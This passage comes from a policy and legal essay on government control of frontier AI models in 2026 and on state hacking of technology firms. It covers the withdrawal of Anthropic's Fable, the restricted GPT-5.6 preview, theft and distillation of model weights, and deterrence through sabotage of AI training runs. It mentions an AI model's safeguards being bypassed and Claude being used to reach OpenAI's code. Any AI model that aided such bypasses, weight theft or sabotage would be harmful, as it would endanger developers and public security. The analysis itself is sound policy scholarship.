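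Rozenshtein suggests the government could better argue that some individual answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use restricted hacking tools. This would justify blocking those answers. It would be much harder to justify banning every answer, including recipes and tax advice, unless the safeguards were so weak that nothing narrower would work, which was the point in dispute. Commerce has its clearest claim over the weights, but controlling those would have affected only the foreign employees who worked with them.

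Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the model counts as informational material, which sanctions law protects. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so there was little left for a judge to block. A short-lived order can therefore be costly for a company but end before any court reviews it.

### From an order to a request

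On 25 June, while Fable was still unavailable, news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and the next day it opened a preview to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

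OpenAI said in its announcement that it had told the government about the partners' participation. It objected that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default, according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July the administration approved a broad release. OpenAI had held a limited preview instead of the open launch it wanted because officials asked, so this meets Weber's test of control even though nobody issued an order.

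In July the administration opened Gold Eagle, the cybersecurity clearinghouse that the June order called for. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure send it the software flaws they find, and officials coordinate the checking of these flaws and decide which need fixing first. The White House (2026) announcement does not mention choosing who may use a model. On 17 July, however, CNBC reported that the government had begun to make that choice through Gold Eagle. Anthropic's Glasswing programme and OpenAI's Daybreak programme had been giving selected organisations early access to models for defensive work. Under the new arrangement, the two companies would need the government's approval before bringing partners into a launch, according to Quartz (2026).

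Constantin (2026) recounts in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that CNBC relied on anonymous sources and that the White House responded that participation was voluntary. This response does not really contradict the report, since a company could be free to stay out of the programme but still have to accept the officials' choice of partners if it joined. The report is more believable because officials had just been involved in choosing who got the GPT-5.6 preview. It is less certain whether Gold Eagle itself has this power, since the June order describes selecting partners as joint work and assigns it to the review framework instead of the clearinghouse.

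### An unpublished framework

Officials had finished the framework by 3 August and went through it with companies at the White House the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but they did not publish it. The best account of its contents is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which draws on people briefed on those meetings. The framework covers a model if it is closed (its developer keeps the weights), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Several officials share the review, and no single office is in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

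The exemption for open models is odd on security grounds, because a developer can't withdraw an open model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable. It makes more sense if open models are well behind the frontier, or if the administration mainly wants more American open models. The exemption would become a serious gap if an open model matched the best closed models at hacking. It also gives a developer that dislikes the review a reason to publish its model's weights.

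A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework in September. The administration had still not released it by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and it remained unclear whether the rules let developers share models with foreign governments. Britain had tested Fable before its release, so this uncertainty affects safety testing as well as diplomacy.

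### Testing the word "voluntary"

De facto licensing is a legally voluntary review that firms cannot in practice decline. Whether the American scheme qualifies depends on what a developer would lose by declining and whether a published standard specifies what officials may ask.

| | On paper | In practice, June to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a developer say no? | Yes | Anthropic refused to withdraw a model; OpenAI agreed to limit a launch |
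| What does refusing cost? | The June order sets no penalty | Anthropic lost the use of two models for up to 18 days |
| What is the published standard? | None, because the benchmark is classified | None, because the framework is also unpublished |
| Who decides on general release? | The developer | OpenAI waited until officials approved |

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he argues that he was right and that the order in practice created an involuntary preapproval regime. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reaches the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which treats the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

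The evidence is good, but both cases happened before the framework existed. Anthropic had already let the government test Fable, and Commerce acted after the company refused a later request to take the model down. The case therefore shows the consequences of refusing officials once, in a hurry, but no developer is known to have declined the August framework and suffered for it. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm that advises companies on the order, is more cautious and warns only that the order's arrangements "could harden into de facto compliance expectations".

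A developer may comply without being threatened if it thinks refusal carries some risk. Suppose Lodestar, the invented developer, expects a new model to earn 10 million a day, and a government review would delay the launch by five days. Taking part would cost 50 million. If Lodestar sees a one in five chance that officials would respond to a refusal by keeping the model off the market for 30 days, refusing would cost 60 million on average, so it will take part. If the review caused a ten-day delay, taking part would cost 100 million and Lodestar would refuse, unless it also feared losing customers for good or being shut out of federal contracts.

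It therefore seems fair to call the scheme de facto licensing for the few companies that build the strongest closed models. An ordinary licence would give them more protection, because applicants can usually read the criteria, get written reasons for a refusal and appeal. Under this scheme, a developer can pass the government's tests and still lose its model a few days later, as happened with Fable.

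### The security case for review

A developer can shut down a hosted model within hours, but it cannot undo attacks already carried out with it. When a model can find unknown flaws in software, giving banks, hospitals and power companies access a month before the public lets them repair some of their own systems before criminals start looking for the same flaws. The Congressional Research Service adds that agencies could use that time to find ways people might abuse a model while its developer can still fix them.

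Leaving the release decision to the developer also has drawbacks. The company gets the revenue from an early launch, while its customers and strangers bear much of the damage if the safeguards fail. Officials may also have intelligence about which systems a foreign power is trying to enter, which a developer usually lacks. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to the June directive because the government issued it without a transparent, fair and technically grounded process.

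Fable is an awkward example for supporters of review. Both the American and British governments examined it before release, as CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out, and another company found the bypass afterwards. Thirty days of testing will miss some problems that millions of users find later. Review could still catch the worst ones, but the case suggests that a government also needs a lawful way to act after release. Review also creates a security risk, because the government would be collecting sensitive details of the most capable models in one place, which would be a target for foreign spies.

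Sacks had backed the directive against Anthropic, but in late June he warned that restricting American models would put the country's lead over China at risk, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A delay of a few weeks probably matters little by itself. Uncertainty about access may matter more, because a foreign customer that has lost a model overnight has reason to look for a supplier outside the US government's control.

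### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government ban on expression before it takes place, and American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed film censorship boards only if they decided quickly, proved that the film lacked constitutional protection, and brought the matter promptly before a judge.

The nearest precedent for AI also concerned export controls. In the 1990s the US government told the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint on speech, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the judges could rule again.

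Publishing a model's code or weights looks fairly similar to what Bernstein wanted to do. Selling access to a running model is a weaker case, since the customer is using a service and learns little about how it works. Ball thinks lawyers need better arguments than the slogan "code is speech." thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, quotes him as saying that the fact that these are language models should "count for quite a bit." People use them to write and to get information, and banning a model stops those uses along with the hacking.

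The government can reply that it wants to restrict a dangerous function, regardless of the ideas the model expresses. A court might well accept this for a model that finds software flaws. A demand that a model give different answers about politics would be much harder to defend. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly make such a demand a condition of release. There is no public evidence that they have done so, but outsiders would have trouble finding out under an unpublished framework.

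The scheme would probably fail the test in *Freedman*, because the order sets no deadline for general release and does not require review by a judge. But a developer that agrees to wait may never challenge the scheme in court, and the government has not formally forbidden it anything. Its customers could sue, but they would face the same problem as the users in *Murthy v. Missouri*, who lost because they could not show that officials had caused the platforms' decisions.

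### Acting without Congress

Congress has never passed a law that requires approval for new AI models. Just Security's article on the "chokepoint state" observes that Trump could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme without a new statute or a plausible basis in an existing one, and that his order cites no such statute. A voluntary scheme doesn't need one. Defenders of the voluntary scheme can also argue that agencies have tested products by agreement for years, and that the threat from hackers is too urgent to wait for legislation.

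That is a reasonable defence of the testing, but not of the directive, which was compulsory and relied on a contested reading of export law. The defence also weakens with time, because an emergency in June cannot explain why a framework was still unpublished in October. Rozenshtein thinks Congress will have to set standards and a process if the government wants to switch models on and off. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily if the government disclosed the restriction, courts could review it and perhaps Congress could override it. Such a statute could still let officials act within hours, but require them to justify their actions afterwards.

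### An advantage for large developers

The order directs officials to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other outside group. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. Open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. A small company approaching the frontier may not know how to prepare for a test that its biggest rivals helped to design.

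The exemptions weaken this objection. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt from the review, and Axios' sources expected that many companies with less advanced systems would be too. The large developers carry nearly all of the direct burden, and OpenAI's complaint about the GPT-5.6 preview suggests that they do not always welcome it.

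Early access may distort competition more than the review does. About 20 companies could use GPT-5.6 for 12 days before officials approved a broad launch. A security firm among them could search its clients' systems with a better tool than its competitors had, and firms outside the group could not find out how to qualify. The order allows early access to last for months, which would increase the advantage.

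War on the Rocks, a national security publication, answers that having no formal institution is worse. In June, one company's private warning led the government to shut down another company's product, and nobody independent checked the claim first. A permanent reviewer that applied the same process to every developer would be harder to use this way, but only if companies could see the process. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a regularly updated measure of computing power or capability, so developers know whether the review covers them. Some of the most capable models already fall below the state thresholds, and a measure of computing power would have the same weakness. A published measure of hacking ability would work better, if officials could describe it without revealing the test.

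## Hacking by states into technology firms

Fable came off the market only because Anthropic obeyed Lutnick's letter. A government that breaks into a firm's systems doesn't need the firm to obey, and often no one there knows about the break-in. The government's gains depend on what it can reach in those systems. Suppose an intelligence service gets into the network of Lodestar, the fictional AI developer.

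The service might only read Lodestar's files to learn who its customers are, what they ask its models and what it plans to release. It might copy the source code or the weights, which would give it a working product. It might make changes that cause Lodestar to unknowingly sell a model that behaves as the service wants. Or it might wreck a training run and leave Lodestar without a model to sell.

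Reading alone does not give the service control in Weber's sense, because Lodestar still makes its own decisions, though the service could use what it learns for blackmail. Stealing a copy of the weights doesn't change Lodestar's decisions either, but it makes some of them ineffective, because even if Lodestar forbids military use and closes accounts, the service will run its own copy for its army. Secretly changing the product is control, because the service makes a design decision that Lodestar would have made differently. The intruders who replaced a number in Juniper's firewalls had this kind of control. Sabotage gives the service only a veto, because it can stop a release but cannot make Lodestar build anything.

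Hackers can also use threats to change a firm's decision. In November 2014 they wiped computers at Sony Pictures, the film studio, and began publishing its internal files. They demanded that Sony withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, and in December they threatened violence against cinemas that planned to show it. The large chains pulled out, more because of this threat than the damage to Sony's computers, and Sony cancelled the release. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied involvement. The cancellation lasted only a few days. After President Obama publicly criticised it, Sony released the film online and in a few hundred independent cinemas by Christmas.

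### Tapping firms that already obeyed orders

In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and Britain's GCHQ were copying data as it travelled between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's, in a project called MUSCULAR. The article, by Barton Gellman and Ashkan Soltani, drew on Edward Snowden's documents and on interviews with officials. Equipo Nizkor reprinted it as *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013). Both companies kept copies of customers' accounts in several places in case one failed, and Yahoo sometimes moved entire email archives from one centre to another. In the 30 days before 9 January 2013 the project sent the NSA 181,280,466 new records, about 70 a second. Some showed only who had written to whom and when, while others contained text, audio or video.

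The NSA was already receiving data from both companies under PRISM, through legal orders.

| | PRISM | MUSCULAR |
|---|---|---|
| How the NSA got the data | The company delivered it | The NSA and GCHQ copied it in transit |
| What it collected | Communications of chosen accounts | Whole streams of data, which it then filtered |
| Outside check | A court approved the rules, though not each target | No court had jurisdiction, and Congress did little oversight |
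| What the company knew | Which accounts the government had chosen | Nothing |
| How the company could resist | Challenge the order in court | Encrypt the links, once it suspected a tap |

Officials declined to explain why the NSA would tap a company that already had to answer its requests, but the looser rules abroad are an obvious reason. In 2011 Judge John Bates of the surveillance court had ruled that a similar but much smaller collection on American soil was illegal. Overseas, the NSA could presume that anyone using a foreign data link was a foreigner. John Schindler, a former NSA analyst who often defended the agency, said its lawyers tried to "maximize collection by exploiting every loophole". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied using the president's authority over foreign intelligence to get around the limits in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but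 the looser rules applied whatever the motive was.

The taps also had advantages over orders. An analyst must know about an account before sending its address to Google, but a copied stream can reveal people nobody had suspected. It can also contain old messages, which allowed what one NSA document called "a retrospective look at target activity". Tapping also gave Google no requests to count, question or leak.

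PRISM had some advantages over tapping a company's network. A company that obeys an order can provide an account's contents in readable form, and redesigning its network does not end its duty to comply. A tap may stop working when the company changes its network, even if the company does not know about the tap. An agency that uses both methods can still collect some data if it loses one.

General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, was asked about the *Post* story before he had read it. He replied that "we do not have access to Google servers, Yahoo servers" and that breaking into the companies' databases would be illegal. *Reason* pointed out that the *Post* had described taps on the circuits between data centres, so his answer did not contradict the report.

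Google had announced a month earlier that it was hurrying to encrypt its links. "It's an arms race," said Eric Grosse, its head of security engineering. Yahoo had not announced a plan to do the same when the article appeared, but it did within three weeks, according to The Next Web's *Yahoo follows Google in protecting user data* (2013). It had encrypted all traffic between its data centres by 31 March 2014, according to IAPP's *Yahoo*.

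Microsoft had no direct evidence that anyone had tapped its customers' data, but it promised to encrypt the traffic between its data centres by the end of 2014. In *Protecting customer data from government snooping*, Brad Smith (2013), then Microsoft's general counsel, compared government snooping to the "advanced persistent threat" posed by sophisticated hackers. He also promised to challenge orders forbidding the company to tell business and government customers about demands for their data. He wanted governments to rely on "legal process rather than technological brute force".

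The encryption did not block PRISM, because the companies still held the keys and had to obey orders. But it pushed the agencies back towards using those orders, which the companies could see and sometimes contest. The companies did this without a court ruling or a new statute, though a leak provided the public case for it.

### Huawei's source code

The NSA began an operation against Huawei, called Shotgiant, in early 2009. Der Spiegel's *Targeting Huawei* (2014), also drawn from Snowden's documents, reports that the agency took the names of 1,400 customers, training material for engineers, the source code of some products, and much of the staff's email, including messages from the founder, Ren Zhengfei. The agency wrote in one document that it had "so much data that we don't know what to do with it".

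One of the NSA's aims was to find out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese army. Der Spiegel found nothing in the documents about whether the agency confirmed its fear that China could spy through the company's equipment. *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (Sanger and Perlroth, 2014) reported that the NSA also meant to exploit Huawei's products to get into the networks of other countries that bought them, including allies. The agency could then watch those networks and, if the president ordered it, attack them.

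Source code helps an intelligence service find flaws that the manufacturer has missed. The service can then get into equipment that Huawei has sold without changing anything at Huawei. That gives it power over Huawei's customers more than over Huawei, which continues to design its products as it likes. The published documents show that the NSA had the code and wanted to use it to enter foreign networks, but not how many it entered.

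The NSA said that it did not steal foreign firms' trade secrets for American companies or give those companies intelligence to help their business, according to the Associated Press's *Report says NSA targeted Chinese tech giant Huawei* (2014). The American government has long treated spying for security as normal and spying for commercial gain as theft. Schneier's *NSA Hacks Huawei* quotes Jack Goldsmith, a law professor and former Bush administration official, who called the distinction "self-serving hairsplitting". The distinction matters to a competitor such as Cisco, which would profit from Huawei's secrets if the NSA shared them, but much less to Huawei's customers. It nonetheless became the basis of a 2015 agreement in which Obama and China's president, Xi Jinping, promised that neither government would knowingly support hacking for commercial advantage.

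### An intrusion that cost China some control

Google detected an attack from China on its own network in December 2009. *A new approach to China*, which Google published the following month, said that the intruders had stolen intellectual property and targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google believed that a main goal was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The intruders reached only two accounts, and saw subject lines and details such as the date of creation, but no messages. Google separately found that outsiders had been getting into dozens of other activists' accounts, probably by deceiving the users or infecting their computers.

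Google did not directly accuse the Chinese government, and Villeneuve (2010), in *Google's New Approach*, called the government's role unclear. The choice of targets suggested an intelligence service, as did a report three years later that the same intruders had reached Google's database of American surveillance targets (The Japan Times, 2013). Former officials did not know how much the intruders had learned.

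Before the attack, China had some control over Google. Since 2006 the company had censored the results on its Chinese search engine, Google.cn, as a condition of operating in China. After the attack, it announced that it would stop. Google (2010) explained in March that the attack, the surveillance and growing restrictions on speech had led to the decision. The company began sending Chinese users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. If the government was behind the attack, its attempt to get information had damaged an arrangement that was working. But Beijing could bear the loss because it could block the Hong Kong site's results, and Baidu, a compliant Chinese search company, was ready to take Google's customers.

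### One stolen key at Microsoft

In May and June 2023 a Chinese group known as Storm-0558 read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. It had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign digital passes, which prove to an email server that a user has logged in. With the key and a flaw in Microsoft's systems, the group could open essentially any account on Microsoft's hosted email service anywhere in the world.

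The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of officials and outside experts, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate". Other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft and still did not know how or when it had happened. It published a probable cause in September 2023, admitted to the Board in November that the account was inaccurate, and corrected it only the following March.

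The State Department discovered the theft, not Microsoft. Its staff had written an alert for unusual mailbox access, using a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence. A department with the cheaper licence might not have noticed the theft. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs as standard, at no extra charge.

Large online services need some dangerous master keys to run, even when no government demands access. No law had required Microsoft to have this key. The case also supports the warning in *Keys under doormats* about guarding escrow keys, since even Microsoft, with its resources, lost one of its most valuable keys and could not work out how.

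Storm-0558 gained information, but there is no sign that it changed any of Microsoft's decisions. The intrusion gave the American government more influence over the company, because the Cyber Safety Review Board could publicly press its chief executive and directors to put security before new features. That influence depended on having a body to review intrusions, and the Trump administration dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Salt Typhoon.

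### Secrets and weights at AI developers

An employee carried out the best-documented theft from an AI developer. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Three years later, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him, he began taking confidential files, thousands of pages in all. They described the chips, machines and software Google uses to train large models, and some contained chip blueprints, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He later founded his own company in China and said it could reproduce Google's AI infrastructure.

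A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the Justice Department said the thefts were for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. In August Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage ones, because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. The judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The government is appealing the espionage ruling. Ding is appealing too, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

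On the evidence so far, this was a private theft. The difference between private and state theft may not last once the files are in China, where a company would find it hard to refuse a request from the security services. But a court cannot convict someone of helping a government merely because the government could have asked for the files later. The State Department could impose sanctions without proving that Ding had meant to help Beijing. In October it sanctioned his company, the start-up programme that had funded it and three related firms for knowingly taking part in or benefiting from the theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had "nothing to do with" stolen secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

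What Ding took would help a rival build models, but the rival would still need chips, data and time. A rival that stole a model's weights would need only the chips to run them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from RAND, an American policy institute, sets out five levels of protection, each defined by the attacker a developer should be able to stop. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, with roughly ten professionals, several months and a million dollars. Level 4 is meant to stop the routine operations of leading states, with about a hundred people, a year and ten million dollars. Level 5 is meant to stop one of the most capable states when the theft is a top priority, with a thousand people and up to a billion dollars.

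The *Financial Times* reported in early December 2026 that security reviews had found Anthropic and OpenAI vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Accounts of the article differ on how weak the companies' security was. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below RAND's level 3, while *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts them "at or just below" it. The difference matters little here, because even a developer at level 3 could not count on stopping an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence service.

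Security researchers have shown how exposed the companies are. A team at Hacktron AI, a security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to reach OpenAI's private code during security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). A developer may guard its model weights very differently from its code. In an earlier break-in, in 2023, a hacker read an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed their technology. The company's executives believed that he was acting alone, and they did not tell the FBI.

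No state appears to have been publicly reported stealing frontier weights, but this is only slightly reassuring because a successful thief has every reason to keep quiet. The closest known state operation used a developer's product instead of breaking into its network. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent in 2025 to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology firms. Few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the model ran on servers it could monitor. If the group had stolen the weights first, it could have run the same campaign without Anthropic seeing it.

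The risk of theft also gives a developer's own government a reason to take more control. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects officials to respond to theft and distillation by requiring permission before anyone hosts a model, releases one or sends its weights abroad. Developers can only promise that a theft is unlikely or would take a while, and he thinks intelligence officials will find such answers inadequate. A government could instead set a security standard and pay to help developers meet it. But weak protection makes it easier for officials to argue that a private company should not guard the weights alone.

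### Copying a model by questioning it

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* attributes 151 million training queries to Alibaba. If each answer had 500 words, they would total about 75 billion words. Training a large model from scratch takes trillions of words, but a stronger model's answers are far more useful per word than ordinary web pages.

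Distillation is a borderline form of intrusion because the customer never enters the developer's systems in the usual sense. The customer opens accounts, asks questions and receives the answers that the developer sells. But the developer's consent is defective, because its terms forbid using the answers to build a rival model and the customer hides that purpose. American computer-crime law may not prohibit this. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not broken the hacking statute, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a bad purpose. Courts could still rule differently on a company that lies to get an account, because it has a weaker claim to be entitled to access than the officer did.

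It is also unclear whether a state is responsible. The advisory accuses companies, and distillation is a common technique that developers use on their own models. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials, in talks with the United States, had defended it as standard practice. Even if Beijing encouraged it, the result is an imitation that may perform worse than the original and lacks the developer's later improvements. Distillation weakens the developer's control over who has its model's abilities, but it doesn't give whoever copies the model any say over what the developer does next.

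### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace between states. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument has five steps:

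1. A state that built superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task, could dominate its rivals. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.
2. Rivals can find out that such a project is under way, because it needs huge data centres and many staff.
3. They can stop it, by means that range from covert hacking to physical attacks on data centres.
4. They would be willing to do so, because retaliation would be less bad for them than domination or disaster.
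5. Each state knows this, so none will make a bid for superintelligence.

The authors think this already describes the position of the great powers, and they want to make that position more stable. They suggest that governments agree on which responses count as more severe, build data centres away from cities and let each other see more of what they are doing.

To stop a project, a rival must notice it in time, correctly judge that it is dangerous, choose to act and then succeed. If each step has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the rival stops the project only about 41 percent of the time. A 41 percent chance of losing a project worth a hundred billion dollars would deter most investors, but it might not deter a government that expected success to make it the dominant power permanently. The assumption that superintelligence is so valuable therefore makes the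 threat more believable but also makes defying it more tempting.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, has argued that detection is the weak point of deterrence. A rival can see a data centre from a satellite, but not a better algorithm. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained some frontier models with less than 10^26 operations supports this, because the size of a training run is an unreliable guide to how capable the resulting model is. Defenders of deterrence can answer that spies and hackers see what satellites miss, which is plausible given the reportedly weak security at the leading developers. But if rivals rely on espionage, every improvement in a developer's defences against theft would also make it harder for them to check what it is doing, so protecting the weights conflicts with preserving deterrence.

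Sabotage that is hard to attribute causes problems for the attacker as well as the victim. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, so a victim may mistake sabotage for a software fault and miss the warning, or suspect sabotage and blame the wrong country. After nine months Microsoft could not explain the loss of a single key, and an interrupted training run could be as hard to diagnose. Unattributed sabotage can still delay a project, but it can deter the next one only if the victim understands why it happened, so the saboteur would have to give up some secrecy.

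Critics also fear escalation. A physical strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power, and many such centres also serve banks and hospitals. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states begin with covert interference and use force only if that fails. Covert interference might be too weak to stop anything, and threats of force might not be believed because carrying them out would be so dangerous. A state that expects its rival to strike later may also decide to strike first.

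The comparison with nuclear weapons seems weakest on recovery, because a developer can restore a training run far more easily than a country can rebuild a city. Lodestar saves a copy of its weights every day during a 90-day training run. If hackers ruin the run on day 60, it loses at most a day of training, plus the time it needs to repair its systems and check that its saved copies are clean. Destroying the chips would cause a much longer delay, but would normally require an attack that risks war. The best reply is that a delay may be enough if governments use it to negotiate. A state could also sabotage the project repeatedly, though each attempt would reveal another weakness for the developer to fix.

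The doctrine would also give governments a strong reason to control their own developers. Most targets of sabotage would belong to private companies, and Washington could not credibly promise Beijing that no American firm was attempting superintelligence unless it could monitor and stop their work. Lodestar's own government would then respond to a foreign threat of sabotage by giving the company instructions.

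### What the law permits

The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation. Section 1030(f) exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of American agencies. The exemption protects officials from prosecution under the Act but gives them no power to hack, so they still need separate authority, such as a warrant or a presidential order. The authority for MUSCULAR was Executive Order 12333, which sets out the powers of the intelligence agencies. Foreign services get no exemption, and in 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. Likewise, the NSA staff who got into Huawei's servers may have complied with American law but broken Chinese law.

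British law sets out the power to hack in much more detail. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue an equipment-interference warrant that lets an intelligence service enter computers and phones. A Judicial Commissioner must approve the warrant, as with a technical capability notice. A targeted warrant can cover all the equipment of one organisation. A bulk warrant can reach far more widely, but must be aimed mainly at people overseas. Officials did not acknowledge until 2015, after campaigners had sued, that GCHQ hacked computers. In 2021 the High Court ruled that the older law had not allowed ministers to issue general warrants covering broad classes of people or property. A company whose systems GCHQ has entered can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, but nobody has to tell the company about the intrusion.

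Police forces hack companies too. In 2020 French police, working with Dutch colleagues, hacked EncroChat, which sold encrypted phones to about 60,000 people, and read its customers' messages for more than two months. French judges had authorised the operation. Three years later Europol, the EU's police agency, counted more than 6,500 arrests and nearly €900 million in seized or frozen assets. Many customers were outside France, and in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state must notify another when it intercepts phones there. The French authorities also kept the method secret on grounds of national defence. The court ruled that if defendants cannot effectively comment on a piece of evidence that is likely to be decisive, national courts must disregard it. The police had strong grounds to believe that criminals relied on EncroChat, but any innocent customers also lost their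 privacy.

The FBI has also entered companies' computers to protect them. In 2021 a Texas court let it remove hackers' access from hundreds of privately owned email servers whose owners had not yet done so. The owners learned of the operation afterwards. It counts as intrusion under the definition used here.

The law between states is much less settled. Most lawyers think that international law does not forbid espionage itself. It does prohibit intervention, which means coercing another state in matters that are its own to decide, but copying a company's files coerces no one. Governments disagree about whether entry alone violates sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. In 2018 Britain's Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, said he could find no specific rule against hacking that falls short of prohibited intervention. France said in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration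 of French systems by another state may violate its sovereignty. MUSCULAR could have been unlawful under the French view wherever the agencies tapped a cable without the local government's consent, but it probably was not under the British view. Britain has an interest in the narrower rule because it runs one of the world's most active hacking agencies, but the lack of settled practice among states gives its position some support.

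Physically destroying a data centre would be easier to classify than hacking it, because a physical attack would normally count as a use of force, which the United Nations Charter forbids except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. A state that bombed a data centre because of a model that might someday be produced there would have great difficulty showing that it faced an armed attack, as self-defence requires.

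Even a hack that clearly breaches sovereignty is a wrong against the state, and a company cannot take a foreign government to the International Court of Justice. National courts offer little more help. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), the D.C. Circuit dismissed a case brought by an American who said that Ethiopia had infected his computer in Maryland with spyware. He relied on an exception to state immunity that required the whole wrong to have taken place in the United States, and the hackers had been working from abroad.

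## Whether firms can resist

A company can do little about a foreign intelligence service that breaks in, but it can argue with an order from its own government, delay it, or redesign the product so that the order achieves less. Alan Rozenshtein's *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) is the leading account of how American technology companies do this. Rozenshtein, a law professor who had worked at the Justice Department, used the term for large companies such as Apple and Google that stand between the government and people's data.

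Rozenshtein's *Surveillance Intermediaries* argues that large technology firms have the means to resist government surveillance, and both financial and ideological reasons to do so. It describes three techniques: insisting on procedure and going to court, designing products that are harder to monitor, and rallying legislators and the public. Scholars had mostly thought that these firms made surveillance easier, because a government can control a few large firms more easily than millions of users. AT&T's conduct was good evidence for that view. The company began helping the NSA within days of the start of a new surveillance programme in October 2001, without a clear legal basis, according to *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a reply to Rozenshtein in the Harvard Law Review.

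Companies still comply with most requests. In the first half of 2017, American law enforcement sent Facebook, Google and Twitter more than 51,000 requests for user data, and each company supplied at least some information in about 80 percent of cases. But this rate is a poor measure of resistance. A company counts as complying if it gives the police a customer's name but cannot decrypt his messages, and as refusing if it rejects a badly drafted request.

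### Yahoo's secret lawsuit

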